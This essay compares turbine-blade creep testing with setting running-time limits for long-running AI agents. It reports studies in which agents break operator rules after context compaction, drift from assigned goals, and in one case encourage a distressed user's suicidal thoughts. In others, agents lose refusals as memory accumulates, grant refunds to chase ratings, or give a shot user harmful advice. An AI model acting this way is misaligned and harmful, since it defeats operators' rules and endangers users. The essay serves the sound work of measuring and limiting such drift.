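# Turbine-blade creep as a precedent for limiting slow failure in long-running AI systems

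## How turbine blades creep and how AI systems change in use

Creep is the slow, permanent stretching of a material under steady load at high temperature. It limits how long a gas turbine blade can stay in service, because the blade lengthens by tiny amounts over thousands of hours and eventually breaks if nobody removes it. Engineers can seldom wait for this to happen at its natural pace, so they run short tests under harsher conditions, extrapolate from the results, allow a margin for error and inspect the blades on a schedule.

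Operators of AI systems face a similar problem. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps using tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Some agents work for weeks or months on one project or for one person, keeping notes as they go, and their behaviour can change over that time even if nobody alters the model. Someone has to decide how long such an agent may run before a person checks it, returns it to an earlier state or withdraws it. Blade engineers' methods are one possible precedent for that decision.

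### The blade and its load

A gas turbine compresses air, burns fuel in it and lets the hot gas expand through rows of blades set around the rim of a disc. The gas pushes the blades and turns the disc, and a shaft carries the power forward to the compressor. Conditions are worst in the first row of the turbine, where the University of Cambridge's teaching notes give the temperature of the entering gas as about 1,400 °C. DoITPoMS's *Creep Deformation of Metals*, a materials science teaching package, gives 1,500 °C for jet engines. The metal stays cooler than the gas because air flows through channels inside the blade and a heat-resistant coating covers it. It may still reach about 1,000 °C while carrying a stress of around 100 megapascals (MPa), roughly equivalent to hanging ten kilograms from every square millimetre.

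Most of that stress comes from the rotation. According to Rolls-Royce's *Trent 1000 durability*, a guide to problems with one of the company's aircraft engines, the high-pressure turbine blades spin at 12,000 revolutions per minute. At that speed a point 30 cm from the axis accelerates inward at about 48,000 times gravity, so each gram of metal there pulls on the metal that holds it with the force of a 48-kilogram weight. The pull runs along the blade from tip to root and lasts as long as the engine keeps its speed. (The company also describes these blades as working 200 °C above their melting point. That can only refer to the gas around them.)

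*Deformation Modelling of the single crystal superalloy CM186 LC* (Daniel, Tinga and colleagues, 2002) gives typical metal temperatures of 850 °C to more than 1,000 °C for the hot parts of gas turbines, with expected creep lives of 10,000 to 100,000 hours. 100,000 hours is more than eleven years of continuous running.

Cold metal, by contrast, stretches slightly under a modest load and springs back when the load is removed. It deforms permanently only above a certain stress, called the yield stress. According to DoITPoMS, this rule holds up to about 0.4 of the metal's absolute melting temperature; above that, permanent deformation can build up at stresses well below yield. Pure nickel, the base of the blade alloys, melts at 1,455 °C, so a blade at 1,000 °C is at about 0.74 of nickel's absolute melting temperature. At such temperatures, atoms move from site to site through the crystal, a process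 called diffusion. Diffusion can change the metal's shape directly. It also helps dislocations, the line-shaped faults whose movement lets a crystal deform, climb around obstacles that would stop them in cold metal. Both processes take time, so the stretch depends on how long the load lasts as well as how large it is.

### The creep curve and the rate law

In the usual creep test, a technician hangs a fixed weight on a hot specimen, often through a lever, and records the specimen's strain (its extension as a fraction of its original length) over time. The textbook curve has three stages. In primary creep, the specimen stretches quickly, then more slowly. In secondary creep, the rate is roughly constant. In tertiary creep, the rate rises again, often as cavities and other defects appear, until the specimen breaks. The time to breakage is called the rupture life.

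DoITPoMS calls this picture "simplistic and potentially misleading", which matters for anyone who hopes to apply it elsewhere. Creep may never reach a true steady state. The test can also cause part of the final acceleration, because the specimen thins as it stretches and the real stress under a fixed weight rises throughout.

Blade alloys depart from the textbook creep curve in more than one way. *Elevated temperature creep deformation of a single crystal superalloy* (Jeffs and Lancaster, 2015) describes the nickel alloy CMSX-4 as the material of choice for high-pressure turbine blades. In *Shear Creep Deformation of the Super Alloy Single Crystal CMSX‐4*, specimens loaded in shear slowed by up to a factor of a thousand during primary creep and showed no pronounced acceleration later. *High temperature creep in a <001> single crystal nickel-base superalloy* reports nearly the opposite for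 the same alloy at 950 and 982 °C, where the creep rate was very low from the start and half the life had gone by the time the strain reached about 1%. The different loading probably explains some of the contrast. Accelerating creep seems more relevant to blades in service, since *Critical assessment 31* (2018), a review of creep models for single-crystal alloys, finds that tertiary creep, the accelerating stage, occurs over most of the relevant temperatures and stresses. An inspector who waited for an obvious change in length could therefore let half the blade's life pass.

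For the secondary stage engineers commonly write the rate of creep as

strain rate = A × stress^n × exp(−Q/RT)

The strain rate is the fractional extension per unit of time. A is a constant that experimenters fit for each material, and stress is the force divided by the area that carries it. The stress exponent n determines how steeply the strain rate rises with stress. Q is the activation energy, the energy per mole required for the atomic process that controls creep. R is the gas constant, 8.314 joules per mole per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvin, or degrees Celsius plus 273. The function exp raises e, about 2.718, to the power in the brackets.

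Temperature appears in that exponential, and Q is large for blade alloys. *Shear Creep Deformation of the Super Alloy Single Crystal CMSX‐4* gives values of 549 to 690 kilojoules per mole, which makes Q/RT about 52 to 65 at 1,000 °C (1,273 K). Running the metal 15 °C hotter raises its absolute temperature by only 1.2%, but this lowers Q/RT by about 0.6 to 0.8 and so multiplies the creep rate by about 1.8 to 2.1. If life shortens in proportion, the blade loses about half of it. Daniel and colleagues cite the same rule from engine practice, that a rise of 10 to 15 °C can halve the rupture life.

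Stress also affects the creep rate, though less dramatically. The same shear tests gave stress exponents from 5.5 to 9.7, so 10% more stress would multiply the rate by about 1.7 to 2.5.

An engineer who misjudges the metal temperature by 15 °C may thus misjudge the life by a factor of two. High-pressure blades in the Rolls-Royce Trent 1000 did not last as long as the company intended, although it does not name creep as the cause. These blades depend on cool air that flows out through tiny holes, and the design of some of the holes "wasn't optimal". Polluted air over certain airports, where conditions had changed since earlier years, made chemical attack and small cracks more likely in another set of the engine's blades.

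The law leaves out primary creep, which DoITPoMS says can contribute a substantial part of the total strain and sometimes most of it. It is also empirical, so its constants are fitted to measurements and hold only within the measured range. *Critical assessment 31* notes recent criticism that a constant exponent oversimplifies what happens in the metal. Engineers still use such laws, with care about the range. They also make use of creep's sensitivity to heat. Hotter tests break specimens sooner, and the Larson-Miller parameter, which combines temperature with rupture time, lets engineers estimate long lives from short, hot tests.

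### Why blades are single crystals

An ordinary metal casting is made of many small crystals, or grains, each with its atoms lined up in a different direction from its neighbours'. The boundaries between grains are the weak places in a hot blade. *Single-Crystal Turbine Blades Earn ASME Milestone Status*, in Machine Design, reports that voids form at these boundaries, chemical activity increases, and grains slip past one another under load. Atoms also diffuse faster along a boundary than through the body of a crystal. Small grains make a cold metal stronger because their boundaries block moving dislocations, but according to DoITPoMS, small grains can speed up creep when diffusion controls it.

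Blade makers dealt with grain boundaries in stages. They first controlled the direction in which the casting solidified, so that long, column-shaped grains grew parallel to the load. This lengthened the path an atom must travel to stretch the grain. They then learned to cast the whole blade as one crystal, which has no grain boundaries where creep damage can gather. This is now routine for many types of blade.

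A single crystal brings a different difficulty, because its strength depends on the direction of the pull. The atoms in these alloys lie in a repeating cubic pattern. Metallurgists write [001] for the direction along an edge of the cube and [111] for the diagonal from one corner through the centre to the opposite corner. Jeffs and Lancaster quote earlier tests on single-crystal superalloys at 760 °C and 750 MPa. Crystals loaded along [001] lasted 1,138 hours, and crystals loaded along [111] lasted 36. The temperature and the stress were the same, and the lives differed by a factor of more than thirty. (At 1,050 °C and 120 MPa the difference nearly vanished, one sign that creep changes character with temperature.)

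Foundries therefore try to align [001] with the length of the blade, the direction of highest centrifugal load, but the alignment is not always exact. When Daniel and colleagues calculated creep curves for crystals tilted by 10, 20 and 30 degrees, the creep rate rose quickly with the tilt, though it changed little between 10 and 20 degrees. These were model calculations for one alloy, so the exact pattern may not hold for others. More generally, a figure such as 1,138 hours is useless without the temperature, stress and crystal direction that go with it. The operating envelope of a claim about life is the range of conditions in which the claim is meant to hold.

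### What a deployed AI agent consists of

An agent is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. The model's responses depend on a very large set of numbers called weights, which the developer sets during training. In most deployments the weights then stay fixed, so the model is the same in its five-hundredth session as in its first unless someone replaces it.

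A model with fixed weights carries nothing over from one use to the next by itself. It works from its context, the text it can read at one moment, which holds its instructions, the user's request and the record of its work so far. The software around the model, called the harness, puts this text together and supplies the tools and the memory. (Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, use "harness" for the whole assembly, model included. Here the word means only the software around the model.)

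The work runs in a loop. The harness gives the model its context, and the model produces either an answer or a request to use a tool. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so the context fills up on a long task. The harness may then carry out compaction, replacing the long record with a shorter summary so that work can continue. This loses some details. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that compresses months of project history into a fixed-size summary and loses rarely used facts, such as which version of a programming interface the project relies on.

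Many agents also have persistent memory, meaning notes or records that they keep from one session to the next. A new session can begin with an otherwise empty context and draw on these notes. Zhu and colleagues write the process as

M(t+1) = U(M(t), H(t); θ)

where M(t) is the memory going into session t, H(t) is the dialogue of that session, and U is the procedure that writes the memory. The symbol θ covers the settings of that procedure, among them the model that does the writing, its prompts and any limit on the number of words. Fixed weights hold one part of θ still. They do nothing to hold M still, and since each version of the memory grows out of the one before it, an early mistake can persist for a long time.

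The memory equation resembles the creep law only slightly here. The creep law gives a numerical rate once its constants are measured, but the memory equation shows only which quantities depend on which others, so nobody can use it to calculate how many sessions an agent will last.

In one case from Zhu and colleagues, a personal planner keeps enforcing a dietary restriction that its user has lifted. Suppose, for illustration, that in the third session the user asks for meals without dairy and the agent saves a note. In the fortieth session the user mentions that dairy is fine again, and the memory procedure stores this as a separate entry without changing the old note. A week later the user asks for a dinner menu, the harness retrieves the old note but misses the new one, and the model plans a dairy-free dinner. The same model, with the same weights, might well have planned the meal correctly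 if it had received both notes with their dates.

A test on the first day would not catch this, because the user has not yet changed anything. The reply also looks sensible to a reader who doesn't know about the change. A single missed update is a sudden fault and has little in common with slow stretching, but the parallel with creep is closer when old notes and lossy summaries pile up and such faults become more frequent with use. This gradual change is called drift, whether or not the model itself changes. Zhu and colleagues report that accuracy generally fell as sessions accumulated in their tests.

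### The task

The problem is setting a limit on running time that will hold for failures too slow to appear in an ordinary test. A creep test may take a few hours or, according to DoITPoMS, many months, while a turbine blade may have to last 100,000 hours. The gap is less obvious for an AI agent because the calendar times are shorter. The main experiments of Zhu and colleagues run for 50 sessions and their longest for 200. A person who opens an assistant five times each working day would reach 50 sessions in two weeks and 200 in eight.

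Testing more copies of an AI agent does not make up for testing each copy too briefly. If a failure takes 500 sessions to build up inside one agent, a thousand agents that each complete 50 sessions may never show it, even though they complete 50,000 sessions in total. Similarly, testing a thousand specimens under load for ten hours each cannot replace testing one specimen under load for 10,000 hours.

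Let T be the exposure at which a system fails, where exposure means the amount of use, measured in whatever unit suits the system, such as hours, sessions or tool calls. The permitted running time is an exposure t such that the probability of failure by t stays under an agreed level everywhere in the operating envelope. At t, somebody must check the system, reset it or withdraw it. A reset returns an AI system to a known earlier state by clearing its context, its persistent memory or both. The probability is hard to estimate because the evaluator has to do it without having watched many systems run as long as t.

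The comparison between creep and AI agents is largely this report's own. Zhu and colleagues, who write about "aging" and "agent lifespan engineering", draw parallels with databases, software and human memory, but not with metal fatigue or creep. A blade and an agent's notes share no physical mechanism, so evidence about nickel alloys cannot show when an agent will fail. The blade engineer's procedure can at most suggest which questions to ask and in what order, and each step needs separate evidence from AI systems.

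To set a limit on a part's running time, the engineer first finds out what changes in the part during service and decides what will count as failure, which may be a set amount of stretch as well as a break. The engineer then checks whether the risk of failure rises with time, because a limit on running time does little good if it does not. Next, the engineer tests the metal under harsher conditions to bring failure on sooner, taking care that it still fails in the way it would in service, and extrapolates from these short tests to the long life that service demands. Subtracting a margin for scatter and error from the estimated life gives the permitted running time. Inspections follow at intervals within that time, and after each one somebody decides whether the part goes back into service, needs repair or has to come out.

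## Identify what changes in an AI system as it runs

A blade engineer has to know the damage mechanism before choosing a remedy. Casting a blade as one crystal removes the boundaries where voids gather, but it does not fix a badly designed cooling hole. Problems in an AI agent can likewise start, for example, in the context, the persistent memory, the tools the agent has written for itself or the software that runs the model. Clearing the context will not correct an error in the persistent memory.

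The kind of problem matters as well as where it occurs, because loss of competence and riskier behaviour need different tests. An agent loses competence when it gets worse at what its user wants, for instance because it no longer knows the user's budget. Its behaviour becomes riskier when it does more of what its operator has forbidden or of what would harm somebody, such as emailing a confidential contract to an outsider. Loss of competence can lead to riskier behaviour, since the agent may forget a safety rule. But falling accuracy on memory questions cannot show that an agent is becoming dangerous.

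Most of the evidence concerns competence. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) sorted 1,419 papers on agents for long tasks and found only 10 about failure theory, reliability or the oversight of long-running agents, although a follow-up search for such papers found more. Security research has a similar gap. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) covered work up to April 2026 and found no benchmark for threats that build up across sessions.

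### Instructions and summaries within one run

A model may lose track of information near the beginning of a long context. Zhu and colleagues tested this in a side comparison in AgingBench, their benchmark for agents in long use. They put the full record of 50 sessions, about 122,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), into the context and asked about facts from the first eight sessions. GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, answered 8% of the questions correctly at the end, down 85 percentage points from its score after session 8. By then the record nearly filled the 128,000 tokens that the model can read at once. GPT-6 Luna still answered 94% correctly, down 6 points, and Claude Haiku 5.5 answered 97% correctly, with no decline.

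There is less evidence on whether models keep obeying instructions than on whether they remember facts. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) cites a study by Gamage in which prohibitions became less effective as the conversation grew longer. Gamage attributes this to the model's attention being spread over more text. In Chen's own check, the model GLM-5.1 never broke a rule that was in an uncompressed context of 5,900 tokens. That is short for an agent, and the check doesn't show what happens at twenty times the length.

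Compaction has a much clearer effect. Chen tested rules that an agent receives while it works, for example through a user's standing instruction or a saved note. Each test session began with such a rule, continued with routine work until the harness compacted the record, and ended with a request for something the rule forbade. A program checked the agent's final tool call and counted a violation if the call would have had the forbidden effect, such as sending an email to an address outside the company. Chen tested seven models on nine rules, running each combination three times under every condition.

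No model broke the rule when it was in the full context. After a single compaction, the models broke it in 30% of sessions. With no rule, they took the forbidden action in 47% of sessions. The rate after compaction was 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5, 41% for GPT-5.4-mini, 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 4% for Gemini-3.5-flash and zero for GLM-5.1.

The summaries had usually omitted the rule. Agents broke it 38% of the time when a second model judged that it was missing from the summary, and never when it was still there. These counts include sessions in which Chen deliberately tried to push the rule out of the summary. When Chen restored the rule by hand, GLM-5.1's violations fell from 60% of cases to none.

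Chen concludes that the failure comes from the model that writes the summary, regardless of which model acts on it. Much of GLM-5.1's good record does come from its own summaries, since it broke the rule in 53% of cases when it worked from DeepSeek's. But the acting model seems to matter too, because when given the same kind of DeepSeek summary, DeepSeek broke the rule in 93% of cases and Claude in 33%.

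Violations rose by 50 points for a company's own conventions, such as a spending limit or an English-only policy, but by 6 points for general safety norms. They did not rise at all for two of those norms, which forbid disclosing a customer's social security number and switching off audit logs. Training has presumably put such refusals into the weights, which compaction does not change, whereas a company's conventions exist only in the context. This is some of the best evidence that an agent's behaviour can become riskier during a run, though many of the broken rules were ordinary office rules, such as which channel to use for a status report, and breaking them does little damage.

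A rule is lost suddenly, but the chance of losing it grows with use. Violations rose from 0% to 78% over four successive compactions. They also rose from 7% to 28% as Chen cut the summary's word limit from 300 to 15. The effect also appeared in working software. With the summariser from LangMem, a memory library for agents, DeepSeek broke the rule in 95% of 20 trials and GLM-5.1 in 70%.

In these tests, violations returned to 0% when the harness kept the rule outside the compacted text and reinserted it word for word after each compaction, which took about 47 tokens. The agents also completed 99% of permitted requests this way, compared with 90% when the rule was simply present in the context. This method only works for rules that someone can write down, so it doesn't protect an understanding that the user and the agent have reached without stating it.

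### Goals

An agent may drift from its instructions even while they remain in its context. Arike, Donoway and colleagues first tested this systematically in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025). They put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund, with the goal of either maximizing profit or minimizing carbon emissions. Each available stock served only one of these goals. They measured drift through action as the drop, relative to an undisturbed run, in the share of the budget invested in stocks that served the agent's goal. If that share was 80% in the undisturbed run and 60% in a test run, the score was 0.2.

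In one experiment, the agent was assigned either profit or low emissions as its goal, then received 30 rounds of news and emails that favoured the other goal but contained no instruction to switch. When the system message, which holds the standing instructions at the start of the context, stated the goal plainly, final scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the low-emissions goal. A more emphatic message, which called the assigned goal the agent's "one and only goal", removed nearly all of the drift.

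Emphasis helped less when the agent had to change course. In another experiment, the agent had instructions in its system message to pursue profit for a while and then return to cutting emissions. The longer the profit phase lasted, the more the agents drifted, and GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did far better. It bought the right stocks in all 240 runs and failed badly only at selling the old ones, when the profit phase had lasted 64 steps and it received messages urging profit.

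Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause. When they replaced the record of the temporary phase with one meaningless message of the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instruction could not explain much of it. They then kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's past replies with nonsense. Drift rose with the number of nonsense replies, which suggests that the models were copying the pattern of their own record. Most of the correlations in this test were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence only suggestive. When they instead emptied the context at the end of the temporary phase, leaving the system message and the fund's holdings as they were, drift no longer increased with the length of the phase.

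Newer models do much better on the original test. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, used the same simulated fund with a score for each step:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in right stocks − money in wrong stocks) / total budget

The score is 0 when all the money serves the goal and 1 when all of it serves the opposite goal. Under pressure for 30 steps, GPT-4o mini drifted again, but versions of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B stayed at 0 apart from small fluctuations.

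The same models kept to the assigned goal less reliably when they took over another model's work. Menon and colleagues let GPT-4o mini run for 30 steps and drift, then gave the whole record to a newer model for another ten. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. Models that reason at length before answering resisted it better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. In a harder version, where GPT-4o mini had first spent 32 steps on a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 did so reliably. An operator who upgrades an agent's model while keeping its history would create much the same situation.

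Some of this drift may come from misunderstanding the instructions. In the harder test, most models invested new money correctly but kept the wrong stocks they already held. GPT-5-mini drifted when the system message did not clearly tell it to reinvest its existing holdings, and stopped drifting when the message made this clear. Goal drift therefore lies somewhere between lost competence and riskier behaviour. The experiments show agents failing to follow an assigned goal, but neither of the fund's goals was harmful, and all the tested models date from 2024 and 2025.

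### Persona

Developers train chat models to act as a helpful assistant, and long conversations can move a model away from that role. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured this inside three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They recorded the models' activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it produces text, while the models played 275 roles from consultant to ghost. They defined the Assistant Axis as the direction given by the difference between the average activations in the ordinary assistant role and the average across the other roles. A model's position along this axis shows how closely its current state resembles the assistant.

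The researchers then had other AI models play the user in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The tested models stayed within the assistant's range when helping with code or writing. They moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI.

Drifting away from the assistant persona involves risk. The researchers gave a model a role and an unrelated question, then made a harmful request. The further the model's first reply was from the assistant persona, the more often it complied with the harmful request, with a moderate correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. The model also complied more when playing a demon than an angel, though the two roles were about equally far from the assistant persona. In one longer conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged the user's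 suicidal thoughts.

It is less clear that anything accumulates. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues infer that the model's position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on its previous position. This looks more like elastic stretch in a metal, which depends on the current load, than like creep. But a conversation still has a history, because a user's fifteenth message depends on the fourteen replies before it.

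The same measurement offers a way to hold the model in place. At several layers of the model, a program applies the rule

h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

where h is the list of activations, v is the direction of the axis and τ is the lowest permitted position. If h·v, the current position, is above τ, nothing changes. If it is below, the program adds just enough of v to bring it back up. This cut harmful replies to prompts that used a role to get round the model's training by nearly 60%, without lowering scores on four tests of ability. It requires access to the model's internals, which a customer who rents a model over the internet usually does not have.

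### Memory across sessions

AgingBench supplies most of the evidence on changes that carry over from one session to the next. Zhu and colleagues divide the changes into four mechanisms:

- **Compression:** the memory loses details as the agent writes and rewrites it.
- **Interference:** the right fact is still there, but similar facts crowd it out.
- **Revision:** a fact has changed, and the agent answers with an old version.
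- **Maintenance:** an operator replaces the model that writes the memory, or otherwise alters the system, and knowledge disappears as a result.

The researchers generated conversations for six kinds of work, including research, software and household planning, and planted facts in them. In the main experiments, all the basic facts appeared in the first eight of 50 sessions. At ten points between session 8 and session 50, the agent answered questions about these facts, and a program compared each answer with the known value. A strong model with the full history in view answered 99% correctly, so the questions were answerable. The researchers also used longer histories of 200 sessions, about 444,000 tokens, to test what happened when one source of difficulty grew, such as the number of times a fact had changed.

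The test covered ten memory systems. Two use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which stores the conversations themselves and fetches passages that seem relevant to a question. Three put the entire memory in the context, and the other five use a model to turn conversations into short entries, then fetch those entries. The table gives selected results with GPT-6 Luna as the model.

| Memory system | How it works | Compression | Interference | Revision | Maintenance |
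|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive RAG | Stores and fetches the original text | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| MemoryOS | Fetches entries written by a model | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.85 | 0.00 |
| SimpleMem | Fetches entries written by a model | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Self-managed | Model keeps its own notes in the context | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Summarize | Keeps a summary in the context | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
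| Consolidating | Repeatedly rewrites a compact memory in the context | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.04 | −0.01 |

The Compression column gives the share of facts missing from the memory at session 50. Interference is the fall in accuracy since session 8 on facts the memory still holds. Revision is the share of changed facts for which the agent gave a version other than the current one. Maintenance is the share of stored facts lost after the researchers replaced the model writing the memory at session 30, minus the share lost in a run where they kept the same model. A negative figure means fewer facts were lost with the replacement.

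Systems that keep everything have trouble finding the right item. Naive RAG gave an outdated version for 54% of changed facts. The Consolidating system did so for only 4%, but it lost 97% of the facts that had never changed.

A better model improves the steps that the model itself performs. Self-managed notes were missing 76% of facts when GPT-4o mini wrote them and 9% when GPT-6 Luna did. Interference in Naive RAG was 0.37 with both models, because a search program selects what the model reads in that setup.

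Zhu and colleagues rightly stress that no system did best on all four mechanisms, but some pairings hardly aged. With Claude Haiku 5.5, self-managed notes lost at most 4% on any measure, and SimpleMem at most 6%. An evaluator therefore can't assume that every agent declines noticeably within 50 sessions. A 50-session run also doesn't show whether a decline would level off.

An upgrade can also do harm. When Claude Haiku 5.5 took over a Consolidating memory from the older Haiku 4.5, another 64% of the stored facts disappeared. The newer model is better in other respects, but it also kept fewer facts when it wrote this kind of memory from the start. The maintenance figures vary a good deal between histories. For the Summarize system in the table, the average is 0.24 and the standard deviation is 0.50.

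Knowing that an answer is wrong does not tell an engineer what to repair. The researchers therefore repeated the questions after replacing parts of the system with perfect ones. In one condition, perfect retrieval delivered every relevant item in the agent's own memory. In another, perfect memory delivered the relevant passages of the original conversations. Both also delivered the competing facts, so the model still had to choose between them. The differences in accuracy point to the faulty stage:

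retrieval error = accuracy with perfect retrieval − ordinary accuracy

writing error = accuracy with perfect memory − accuracy with perfect retrieval

use error = 1 − accuracy with perfect memory

Naive RAG with GPT-6 Luna answered 62% of the factual questions correctly at session 50. Its writing error should be zero because it stores the original text, and its use error is close to zero because GPT-6 Luna almost never failed when it had clean evidence. Nearly all of the missing 38 points must then come from retrieval, so the repair is a better search. A better search would not have helped if the fault had been in the writing. Zhu and colleagues treat such results as signs of the likely stage of failure rather than exact measurements of cause, partly because a model may use evidence less well when it is mixed with other text.

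Memory and search can't prevent some failures. With the full history in its context, GPT-6 Luna could give the current value of a fact that had changed many times, but it was nearly always wrong about how many times the fact had changed. An agent that needs such a count probably has to update it after each change.

### Why wrong answers look right

In one AgingBench history, the user mentions a library membership number, 46912. Later sessions mention an uncle's number, then a cousin's, and eventually a dozen numbers belonging to other people. When the user asks for their own number, the search may return the uncle's. It is the right kind of number from a conversation about the right subject, so the model has little evidence that it is wrong. GPT-4o mini with Naive RAG seldom answered that it did not know, and increasingly gave someone else's value.

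The test encouraged this to some extent. It required the name or number alone, with no explanation, and Zhu and colleagues warn that this format discourages a model from admitting ignorance. They therefore also tried requests that needed the fact without asking for it, such as drafting an email to the user's nutritionist. Accuracy was even lower on these requests, starting with the earliest sessions. Most of the failed drafts still looked complete. Some used the wrong value, some left it out, and others contained a placeholder. The model asked the user for the fact in only a minority of the failures. A person checking the replies for signs of confusion would miss many of these errors.

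All of this measures recall. AgingBench counts a forgotten allergy, which could hurt someone, the same as a forgotten car rental company. It also does not test whether the agent becomes more willing to do harm.

### Agents that rewrite their own memory, tools or weights

Some agents are meant to change, because they learn from experience. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested whether this learning makes agents less safe. They mainly studied risky behaviour and found large effects.

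One coding agent, built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, kept notes on lessons from its past attempts at ordinary software repairs. Before it had any notes, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful programs. After three rounds of repairs, it refused 54.4%, and the share of requests for which it produced a working harmful program rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The model's weights did not change during this time. Because the comparison is between an agent with notes and one without, part of the effect could come from having any long stretch of coding advice in the context.

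Agents can also learn the wrong lesson from success. The researchers wrote 40 cases in which an agent's memory linked an action with good ratings, then posed a new problem where that action was wrong. A medical agent whose past patients had liked reassurance told a user who had been shot to breathe deeply. Several leading models of 2025 chose the wrong action in more than 60% of cases, and no model chose it without the memory. Because the researchers wrote the memories themselves, the figure measures the effect of a bad memory, not how often one arises.

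In a simulated customer-service job, the agent's memory built up on its own. Its safety held steady for 50 rounds and had collapsed by round 60. Between those rounds, according to the logs, the agent granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and began to treat refunds as the way to get good ratings. The collapse was sudden, and the earlier checks gave no warning of it.

Self-training, which changes a model's weights, looked more like creep. Shao and colleagues let two small Qwen models train themselves for 200 steps on coding problems that the models generated, and checked every ten steps whether they still handled harmful requests safely. Safety fell gradually, although the training material contained nothing openly harmful.

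Tools and working procedures can also carry risk forward. In one test, eight models did a harmless task and then a similar one with a security trap, and on average they wrote and reused tools unsafely in 65.5% of cases. Two tasks cannot show that the problem grows with use, but an agent that keeps its tools will also keep their flaws. In another test, a program spent 20 rounds improving an agent's procedure for writing code. The agent refused only 36.3% of harmful requests before the changes and 5.6% afterwards. The new procedure generated several solutions and tended to pick the most detailed, which for a harmful request was often the most harmful.

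The remedies only partly worked. Telling the coding agent to treat its notes as references rather than rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%. Extra safety training raised a self-trained model's rate of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its rate before self-training.

### The serving software, and a decline that nobody observed

A serving program loads the agent's model onto a graphics processor and answers requests. Long-running programs often deteriorate, for instance by failing to release memory they no longer need. Cotroneo and Cukic (2026), in *Characterizing Software Aging in GPU-Based LLM Serving Systems*, looked for such deterioration in six 36-hour runs, most under heavy load. They used several versions of common serving software, all with the same small Qwen model.

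Users would have noticed almost no change, because response time, output speed and the share of dropped requests stayed level in nearly every run. The clearest exception was one system whose typical response time rose by about 2% over the 36 hours. One overloaded system dropped 15.6% of requests, but it did so throughout. Memory use did grow in the three main systems, by 1.8 to 157 kilobytes an hour. The highest rate would add about 110 megabytes in a month, which is minor for such a machine. This null result is useful for an evaluator deciding where to look, though 36 hours is short and the researchers did not examine whether the model's answers changed.

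By contrast, Rath (2026) reports in *Agent Drift* that drift cut task success by 42%, from 87.3% to 50.6%, and became detectable after a median of 73 interactions. These much-quoted figures come from 847 simulated workflows, not from agents in service. Rath modelled the behaviour of agents based on GPT-4 and two Claude models, and set the correct answers through the parameters of the simulation. The 42% also compares workflows that scored badly on a stability index with workflows that scored well. That index already includes errors and human interventions, so the low group performs worse partly by definition. The figures may be useful as a hypothesis, but they cannot help anyone set a permitted running time.

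### What a reset removes

A reset can only remove what has accumulated in the context or the persistent memory. Two entries below have direct support. When Arike and colleagues emptied the context, goal drift no longer grew with the length of the earlier phase, and Shao and colleagues' agents behaved far more safely without their memories. The other entries are inferences from where each change is stored. A reset does not undo what an agent has already done in the world. In the investment test, the fund still held the same stocks after the context was emptied.

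| Mechanism | Mainly affects | What accumulates | Does a reset remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing context | Competence; perhaps obedience to rules | Text between the instructions and the present | Yes, by clearing the context |
| Compaction | Obedience to rules, and so risk | Omissions from successive summaries | Yes, if the harness then loads the original rules again |
| Goal drift | Pursuit of the assigned goal | Examples of the agent's own earlier behaviour | Yes, by clearing the context |
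| Persona drift | Risk | Perhaps little, since the latest message matters most | Yes, but the same subject can bring it back |
| Compression | Competence | Details missing from the memory | No, unless somebody has kept the original record |
| Interference | Competence | Similar facts that compete with the right one | Yes, but clearing the memory removes the right fact too |
| Revision | Competence | Outdated versions of facts | Yes, but the agent must learn the current version again |
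| Maintenance | Competence | Facts lost after a change of model | Only by restoring a copy of the memory from before the change |
| Lessons in memory | Risk | Notes that favour harmful or unsuitable actions | Yes, by clearing the memory |
| Self-made tools and procedures | Risk | Flawed programs and working methods | No, somebody must remove or replace them separately |
| Self-training | Risk | Changes to the weights | No, somebody must restore the earlier weights |
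| Serving software | Neither, within 36 hours | Computer memory that the program fails to release | No, but restarting the program should |

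## Define the failure and test whether its risk rises with time

Resetting an AI agent is worthwhile only if the agent becomes more likely to fail as it runs. If it is as likely to fail in its first session as in its sixtieth, resetting it after thirty prevents nothing and may bring back mistakes it had learned to avoid. Engineers can usually assume that a turbine blade's risk of failure rises with time, because a blade under load and heat keeps stretching. Whether the risk also rises for AI agents is an open question, and nobody can answer it before deciding what counts as a failure.

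### State the failure, the exposure and the envelope together

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a reliability claim is meaningful only with a definition of failure, an operating envelope and evidence. For an agent, failure should include unacceptable conduct as well as wrong results, so an agent that reaches the right answer by using a password without permission has failed. The envelope specifies the intended users, expected inputs, tools and any hostile conditions the agent should withstand. The evidence holds only while all of these stay materially the same.

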